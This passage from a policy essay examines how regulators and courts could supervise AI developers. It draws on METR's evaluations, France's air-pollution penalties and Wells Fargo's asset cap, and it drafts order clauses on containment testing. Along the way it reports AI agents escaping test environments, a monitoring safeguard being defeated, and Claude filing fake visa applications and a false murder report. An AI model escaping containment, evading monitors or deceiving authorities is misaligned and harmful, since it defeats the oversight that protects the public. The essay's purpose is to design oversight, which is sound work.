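METR avoids part of the problem by accepting no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free computing credits, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It still depends on companies to invite it back. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the text of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final version. METR has also criticised Anthropic publicly. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did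 not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic gave METR much wider access five months later, which is a good sign, but other companies may not tolerate such criticism.

### Whether there are enough experts

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He compared the team with the much larger teams of examiners at big banks, and he expects its members to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

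He is right about a full audit. But a small team can still find serious faults, as the two people did in their three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system. METR also assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one pilot exercise in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. An authority with few experts should therefore give them narrow tasks, such as breaking out of one test environment, and use the same experts at several developers.

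Rules against conflicts of interest make the shortage worse. Members and staff of the Google committee can't work for Google or its competitors for a year after they leave. The parties' proposed list of competitors includes Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026). An AI expert who accepted this condition would give up many of the best-paid jobs in the field. An authority could pay experts for that year, or borrow them from universities they plan to return to. Dropping the rule would be cheaper, but an examiner who hoped to work for the developer next year might hesitate to criticise it.

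### Trade secrets

Developers reasonably worry that outsiders will reveal how their models work, but protecting that information can make a published assessment almost impossible to check. In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the missing evidence in general terms.

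Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that concerned METR. If he is right, publishing everything would be a mistake, but a regulator bound by confidentiality could still read the full version.

Microsoft's case suggests that such access can work, since the committee's experts had the right to read its source code for years. The FRONTIER Act doesn't make clear whether the government would receive the full yearly audit. One clause would have developers send it a redacted copy, while another requires an unredacted copy of any publication from which they remove material. Congress would need to settle which applies.

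### Checking safety instead of procedure

An auditor can confirm that a company followed its plan without learning whether the plan works, as Facebook's assessors did. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would have the same weakness. A verification body, by contrast, could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a suitable repair that the developer failed to make. This gives it a strong reason to look for faults, but may also encourage it to list many minor warnings, mainly to protect its licence.

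METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report shows that outsiders can judge the substance of a report. METR objected to the sample size and question framing of a survey of Anthropic's staff, and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk. The attack on OpenAI's monitoring system was a more direct test, because it showed ways to get past the safeguard itself. But neither review required the company to fix anything. METR has also warned that its review methods would not hold up against a developer that set out to deceive it.

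A supervisory order could supply the missing duties:

> The authority shall choose an examiner who has no other business with the developer. The developer shall pay each quarter's fees in advance into an account the court controls. The examiner may inspect any test, record or period that bears on containment, and shall try to defeat each safeguard before the authority approves it. The examiner shall send every report to the authority and the developer at the same time. The developer shall answer each finding within ten working days, and may request redactions only in the public version.

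The examiner's report should also give the hours spent and the methods tried. If two people fail to break a safeguard in three weeks, the authority learns that the safeguard withstood three weeks of their effort. Hundreds of AI agents working day and night could try far more attacks in the same time, so the examiner should also use agents to test the safeguard, inside a second environment with no outside connection.

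## What happens when a date is missed and when supervision ends

An examiner can report that a developer has missed a date, but the authority has to decide what to do about it. Its options range from asking for an explanation to putting someone else in charge.

| Response | Who decides | How fast it can take effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The authority's staff | Days | South Africa's grants agency had to explain each missed date under oath |
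| Revised date | The judge, or an official named in the order | Days to weeks | A British judge allowed a short extension for a draft air-quality plan |
| Closer reporting | The judge or regulator | By the next report | The South African court moved from quarterly to monthly reports |
| Periodic penalty | A court, or a regulator whose statute allows it | Months to years | France's payments for polluted air |
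| Limit on activity | A court or regulator | At once if the order already contains it, otherwise weeks or longer | The caps on Boeing's production and Wells Fargo's assets |
| Substitute management | Usually a judge | Often years | The receiver for medical care in California's prisons |

Requiring the developer to explain a missed date is the mildest response, but the authority needs that explanation to choose among the others. A developer that underestimated a difficult job may need a new date. One that assigned too few engineers needs a reason to assign more, such as a penalty. If the developer's staff don't know how to do the job, a penalty won't teach them, and the authority should stop the dangerous activity until they learn or the developer hires someone who knows how.

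The authority can act much faster if the order already specifies what happens when a date is missed. Suppose the order bans certain tests from 1 June unless a safeguard has been shown to work by then. If the safeguard isn't ready, the developer has to stop those tests and ask for permission to restart. Without such a term, the authority has to collect evidence, hear the developer's side and perhaps defend its decision on appeal while the tests continue. An automatic stop would be too harsh for a report that arrives a day late, so it is better to reserve it for milestones that protect the public directly.

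The authority also does not have to take the steps in order. If agents escape again, asking for monthly reports before suspending the tests would make little sense.

Judges rarely replace an organisation's managers with a receiver, and a receivership can be hard to end. The one that a court ordered in 2005 for California's prison medical care was still running 20 years later. In an AI case, a judge could put an outsider in charge of only the test environment, with power to stop any test. But few people could do that job, and many of them work for the developer's competitors.

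### France's payments for polluted air

France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, has used periodic penalties against the government. In July 2017 it ordered the government to draw up and carry out plans to bring nitrogen dioxide and fine particles within legal limits in 13 areas as soon as possible. The government had to send the plans to the European Commission by 31 March 2018.

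In July 2020 the court found that the government had still not taken the necessary measures in eight areas. It gave the government six more months and threatened a penalty of €10 million for each half-year of delay after that. The penalty was the highest an administrative court had ever set to make the French state obey a ruling, according to the Conseil d’État (2020).

The court had to decide after each period whether the government owed the money. The final decision, the Conseil d’État's *Association Les Amis de la Terre France et autres* (2025), lists the results.

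| Period | Date of decision | Penalty | Areas where the court found the government had not fully complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July 2021 | August 2021 | €10 million | Paris, Marseille-Aix, Grenoble, Lyon and Toulouse |
| July 2021 to July 2022 | October 2022 | €20 million | Paris, Marseille-Aix, Lyon and Toulouse |
| July 2022 to July 2023 | November 2023 | €10 million | Paris and Lyon |
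| From July 2023 | April 2025 | None | None, although Paris was still over the limit |

The first payment order came 40 months after the deadline for the plans. The judges had reviewed the government's measures as well as the pollution readings, and found that some measures might never take effect and that nobody had assessed what they would achieve, according to the Conseil d’État's *Pollution de l’air* (2021). In 2023 they halved the rate to €5 million per half-year because only two cities still exceeded a limit. French law also lets judges reduce or cancel such a penalty even when the government has not complied, so it was never certain that the government would have to pay the full sum threatened.

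The government had to pay €40 million in total, but most of it stayed in the public sector. Les Amis de la Terre, the environmental group that brought the case, received €160,000. About 86 per cent went to four national public bodies that work on the environment, health and planning. The judges had few better choices, because money paid into the state budget would have gone back to the party that owed it. A private company would lose the money, so the same penalty would have more effect on a company of modest means than on a government.

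In the Paris area, the number of people exposed to nitrogen dioxide above the limit fell from 400,000 in 2019 to 5,000 in 2023, according to the Conseil d’État's *Air quality*. The highest annual average at any Paris station fell from 83 micrograms per cubic metre in 2017 to 44 in 2024, against a limit of 40. No area has exceeded the fine-particle limit since 2023.

It is hard to tell how much the penalties contributed. Cleaner cars were replacing old ones anyway, and nitrogen dioxide also fell sharply in Britain, where the courts set deadlines but no periodic penalty. The Conseil d’État's *Air pollution*, which covers the 2023 ruling, notes that since the previous year's penalty, no new measure had been introduced in Paris that would quickly and significantly clean the air. The Greater Paris authority had also postponed a ban on some older vehicles until 2025, so the national government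 was paying partly for a delay that another public body had chosen.

In April 2025 the court ruled that the government had fully carried out the 2017 order. The campaigners had asked it to impose another €20 million penalty for the latest year and to double the penalty rate. The judges refused because they considered the measures precise and credible enough to bring Paris within the limit soon. One measure lowered the speed limit on the Paris ring road from 70 to 50 kilometres an hour in October 2024. Over the next five months, the average at one of the worst stations was 5.9 micrograms lower than a year earlier. Forecasts showed two stations at 41 micrograms in 2025 and none over 40 in 2026.

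So the French judges relied on a forecast to end supervision, as the South African judges had with the grants agency, but the French judges had better evidence. A month later, France's National Assembly voted to abolish low-emission zones, which both the Paris and Lyon plans relied on. That vote alone did not change the law, but it showed that others could withdraw measures the forecast depended on.

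### The cap on Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, admitted in 2016 that its employees had tried to meet sales targets by opening accounts without customers' permission. A later review found about 3.5 million such accounts. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the U.S. central bank, issued an order that every Wells Fargo director had to consent to.

The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) gave the bank 60 days to submit one plan for how the board of directors would supervise management and another for how the bank would manage its compliance and operational risks. Each plan needed a deadline for every component. Once the Fed approved a plan, the bank had ten days to adopt it and could not change it without permission. The board had to report every quarter, and outside experts acceptable to the Fed had to review the improvements.

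The order also stopped the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, when it had about $1.95 trillion in assets. The Fed calculated the bank's size from a form the bank already filed. It used an average over two quarters, so a brief rise didn't count as a breach. To have the cap lifted, the bank had to get its plans approved, carry them out and pass the first outside review.

Executives expected to do all this by the end of 2018, Banking Dive reports. The first plan was due on 3 April that year, but by March 2020 the bank still had not submitted an acceptable one, according to the House Financial Services Committee (2020). The committee's Democratic staff blamed directors for letting managers repeatedly submit deficient plans. Republican staff disagreed about the role of earlier regulators but described the same failure, reporting that submissions were often late or incomplete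 and typically amounted to "a plan for a plan" (House Financial Services Committee Republicans). Managers knew too little about risk management and paid consultants to write key parts of the plans.

The Fed reportedly approved the overhaul plan only in 2021, so planning took about three of the seven years. The bank then had to carry out the plan, and it sent the outside review to the Fed in September 2024. The Fed lifted the cap on 3 June 2025 after making its own assessment (Federal Reserve, 2025). It ended the rest of the order on 5 March 2026, after a second outside review was complete and it had determined that the improvements were effective (Federal Reserve, 2026).

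The asset cap cost Wells Fargo about $39 billion in missed profits "by one measure", according to a Bloomberg article that InvestmentNews carried as *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth*. A 2020 estimate put the cost of the first two and a half years at $4 billion, assuming that the bank would otherwise have grown at the industry's average rate. The later figure covers a much longer period but is also more than three times as high per year, so the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Over the seven years, other large U.S. banks increased their assets by 18.5 to 141.8 per cent, according to *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* (2025).

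By late 2024, Wells Fargo was also spending $2.5 billion a year more on risk and control than in 2018 and had added 10,000 staff in that area, according to The Daily Upside's *Wells Fargo's costly asset cap likely to be lifted in 2025*. That spending is better seen as the cost of fixing the problem than as part of the punishment.

### A payment or a limit on growth

A company that can afford a fine may pay it and carry on. A limit on growth takes away something the company wants, and the loss increases the longer it delays. The Fed did not have to calculate a penalty or return every six months to collect it. A limit can also keep the danger from spreading while the company works on its plan.

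But even a loss of perhaps $39 billion did not make Wells Fargo comply quickly. If the congressional staff were right about its managers, the delay came more from the bank's inability to write a good plan than from any lack of desire to escape the cap. The directors could have replaced those managers sooner, and stronger pressure at the start might have persuaded them to. The Fed had reserved the power to add restrictions if progress was unsatisfactory.

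A limit on growth can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo's market value is down $220 billion since Fed cap* (2020) describes how companies drew on credit the bank had promised them when the pandemic began, which increased its assets and left less room under the cap for other customers. The Fed relaxed the cap in April 2020 so that the bank could make emergency loans to small businesses. An order that limits an activity should therefore specify who can grant an exception, and for what.

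For an AI developer, computing power is the closest equivalent to a bank's assets. An authority could limit the computing time a developer uses for training, or only the time it uses to test agents with their safeguards off. The narrower limit is easier for a court to justify because it addresses the breach directly. The broader one would put more pressure on the company but could stop useful safety research. Either limit would need reliable records of computing time, but AI developers do not yet file a standard form like the one the Fed used.

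A developer with limited computing power could also find ways to build a more capable model from the same amount of computing. InsuranceNewsNet's *What’s next for Wells Fargo as growth limit penalty ends?* quotes an analyst who said that the growth cap had forced the bank to be creative about making money. A limit on computing alone would not keep the danger constant, so the developer would still have to test each new model.

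Restricting one AI developer would also benefit its competitors. Siddharth Vij, who co-wrote a study of the asset cap on Wells Fargo, estimated that it cost the bank 2.2 per cent of all U.S. bank deposits. If customers and researchers moved from a restricted developer to one with weaker safeguards, the public might be no safer. This is a good reason to restrict only the dangerous tests, and to impose the same restriction on every developer that runs them.

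### What an AI developer could have to pay

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the supplier of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual turnover, which takes in $1 million in less than half an hour, could be fined up to $600 million under the AI Act.

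In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, IBTimes UK reports. The total depends on what the judge counts as a violation. If the judge counted each of the roughly 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be about $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). It could be far larger if the judge counted every misleading statement that reached a customer. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the company had made a very large number of misleading communications.

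California's demand for OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct could matter more to the company than the penalties. The suit would also force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

The White House's Super Intelligence Force has not specified a penalty for AI companies that report incidents late or fail to repair the harm. After Anthropic reported that Claude had submitted fake visa applications and a false murder report, the task force declared that companies have a national security duty to report such incidents and repair the harm. It warned that late reports and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated", according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report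 incidents* points out that the initial press account did not say how the government would check compliance either. A developer might still comply to protect its relationship with the government.

### When a fine deters a company from hiding a delay

Suppose a developer realises it will miss a containment deadline. If it tells the authority, it must suspend some tests, which will cost it, say, $50 million. If it hides the delay, it risks a fine.

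Let *D* be the cost of disclosure, *F* the fine and *p* the probability that the authority discovers the delay. A developer that cares only about money will disclose the delay if the expected fine is larger than the cost of disclosure:

*p* × *F* > *D*, or *p* > *D* ÷ *F*.

With a $1 million fine, the developer would hide the delay even if it were certain to be caught, because hiding it would save $50 million. With a $600 million fine, it would disclose the delay if the probability of discovery exceeded about 8 per cent (50 ÷ 600).

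The calculation holds only if the authority imposes and collects the maximum fine. If the developer expects to pay only a tenth of the maximum, or $60 million, the threshold rises to 83 per cent. If it expects the full fine but thinks there is an even chance that a court will cancel it, as the court in Rome cancelled OpenAI's Italian fine, the threshold is about 17 per cent. A fine due years later also counts for less today.

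On the other hand, the calculation counts only the fine, and a company could lose more than that when the truth comes out. If exposure would also cost the developer $200 million in lost contracts, a chance of detection of about 25 per cent (50 ÷ 201) would be enough to deter concealment, even with a fine of only $1 million. Executives may also fear losing their jobs or being charged with lying to a court. Some would disclose the delay because it is the right thing to do, while others would convince themselves that nobody will notice.

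The authority can change all three quantities. It can raise *F*, for example by treating each false report as a separate violation, and raise *p* through inspections and protection for employees who speak up. It can also lower *D*, for example by letting the developer keep running its safer tests after admitting a delay. If disclosure then cost only $5 million, a $600 million fine would deter concealment at a probability of less than 1 per cent. The authority shouldn't lower *D* by letting dangerous tests continue, though, because the calculation leaves out the harm that an escaped agent could do to others.

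### How supervision ends

Supervision can end on a fixed date, when the party meets stated criteria, or when the party persuades a judge that circumstances have changed. The FTC's orders usually expire after 20 years. The Wells Fargo order had no expiry date and ended when the Fed was satisfied. An expiry date gives the party certainty, but a party that is behind schedule can wait for that date unless the authority can extend it, as the judge did with Microsoft. Completion criteria avoid that problem, but vague criteria can make supervision last indefinitely.

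The U.S. Congress chose a compromise in the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996, which lets either side ask to end a court order about prison conditions two years after it is issued. The judge must then end the order unless he or she finds in writing that it is still needed to correct a current violation of a federal right and goes no further than that requires. If the judge refuses, the prison authorities can ask again a year later. Prisoners therefore have to show that the violation persists, even though the order itself has sometimes been preventing it.

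A two-year rule of this kind would be risky for AI testing. A developer could point to two years without a known escape, but the next escape might come from a model that did not exist when the judge ended the order. Requiring the developer to prove that its safeguards still work would be safer than requiring the authority to prove that agents are escaping.

In *Horne v. Flores* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much circumstances must change before a court lifts or changes an order. Families in Nogales, Arizona, had sued the state in 1992 for doing too little for pupils who were learning English. A federal judge ruled in their favour in 2000 and later ordered the state to increase its funding. When the legislature missed a deadline, he imposed fines that began at $500,000 a day. The fines had passed $20 million by the time the legislature enacted a new funding law in March 2006,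 but an appeals court later cancelled them.

State officials asked the courts to end the order because the schools had improved in other ways, including better teaching methods and management. The lower courts refused, but the Supreme Court ruled five to four that they had focused too much on whether the state had increased the funding and should have asked whether it was now obeying the law by other means. If the state had found a durable remedy, the Court said, the order had to end. The dissenting judges thought the lower courts had already considered the changes properly, and feared that the ruling would make such orders harder to enforce. After further hearings, the trial court ended the case in 2013.

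The majority's approach suits an order that leaves the method to the developer. If a developer promised a network filter but contained its agents equally well by another method, it would make little sense to keep supervising it until it installed the filter. The "durable" requirement is harder to apply to AI developers than to schools, because a new model might get past a safeguard that contained the previous one, whereas improved teaching methods can last for years.

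### Long supervision and early release

Ross Sandler and David Schoenbrod, law professors who had earlier brought public-interest lawsuits, criticised long-running court orders in *Democracy by Decree* (2003). They argued that such an order against a city or state often passes control of a public programme to a small group of lawyers, officials and court-appointed experts who negotiate in private. Newly elected leaders inherit their predecessors' promises and cannot easily change them. A 1979 lawsuit over special education in New York City was still going when the book came out. Sandler and Schoenbrod wanted judges to order no more than the law required and to let new officials reconsider old agreements.

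Their democratic objection applies less to a company, since nobody elects its managers. But an AI order could also leave a judge, two sets of lawyers and a few specialists to set testing policy for a technology that affects everyone. If other developers copied the terms to avoid being sued, this small group would in effect write rules for the whole industry. Publishing the plan, the main results and the reasons for any change would make this arrangement easier to accept, and the legislature could replace the order with a general law.

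International supervision can be just as slow. When the European Court of Human Rights finds a violation, the government normally has six months after the judgment becomes final to file a plan for correcting the violation or report that it has done so. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe's 46 members, then supervises the case until it is satisfied. According to the Council of Europe, about 3,900 judgments were pending at the end of 2024. The committee has recently closed roughly 900 to 1,000 a year, so the backlog is about four years' work. Some cases take far longer. The court ruled against Britain's ban on voting by prisoners in 2005, but the committee did not close the case until 2018, after Britain made a small change that affected about 100 prisoners at a time.

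A case may run long because the government is resisting or because the problem is hard to solve, so its length does not prove that supervision is useless or should have ended sooner. A supervisor can also grow weary over time and may accept a remedy in the thirteenth year that would have looked inadequate in the second.

Ending supervision too early also has risks, as the failure of South Africa's grants agency showed. Before the cap on Wells Fargo was lifted, Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the Fed not to act too soon, citing another bank regulator's September 2024 enforcement action. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, accepted that the bank had met the required standard. But he said that its management, board and supervisors would all have to keep up their efforts, according to RegReport's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025).

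The Fed reduced the risk by ending the order in two stages. It lifted the limit on the bank's growth in 2025 but kept the requirements for plans and reports in force for another nine months while the bank showed that the improvements worked. An authority could also end an AI developer's order in stages, first allowing more kinds of tests, then accepting less frequent reports, and finally lifting the ban on the most dangerous tests.

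### An end date when the models keep changing

If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it will grow 64-fold in two years. If it doubles every 196 days, it will grow about 13-fold. A successful test in 2027 might therefore be weak evidence about a model in 2029. A court or regulator that set a fixed end date for supervision would be assuming that the risk will have passed by then, which nobody can know in advance.

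An order with no end would also be a mistake. The developer would have less reason to invest in lasting safeguards if they could never earn its release, and the order might still require safeguards that everyone else had abandoned. The authority could instead tie release to repeated success as the models become more capable:

> The developer may apply to end this order after 1 March 2029. The authority shall agree if the developer has reported every escape on time and each of its last three new models (a) passed the containment tests before its first internal use, (b) scored clearly higher than the model before it on a test of agents' ability to break into computers, and (c) had safeguards that the outside examiner tried and failed to defeat.

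The requirement for higher scores keeps the developer from counting three minor updates as new models. Three successes would show that the developer can keep improving its safeguards as its models change, which is closer to a durable remedy than any single safeguard is. They would not prove that the fourth model is safe. A developer that stopped building more capable models could never qualify under this clause, so the authority should let it apply too, on condition that the order resumes if it starts building them again.

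The authority also has to consider what will replace the order. Wells Fargo returned to ordinary bank supervision, in which examiners can still inspect its records and demand corrections. An AI developer in California would return to SB 53, which gives no official the power to reject its plan. Until a permanent regulator has that power, the authority should keep at least two duties in force after the rest of the order ends: testing containment before using a new model and reporting any escape within days. If the developer breaches either duty, the authority should be able to restore the full order.
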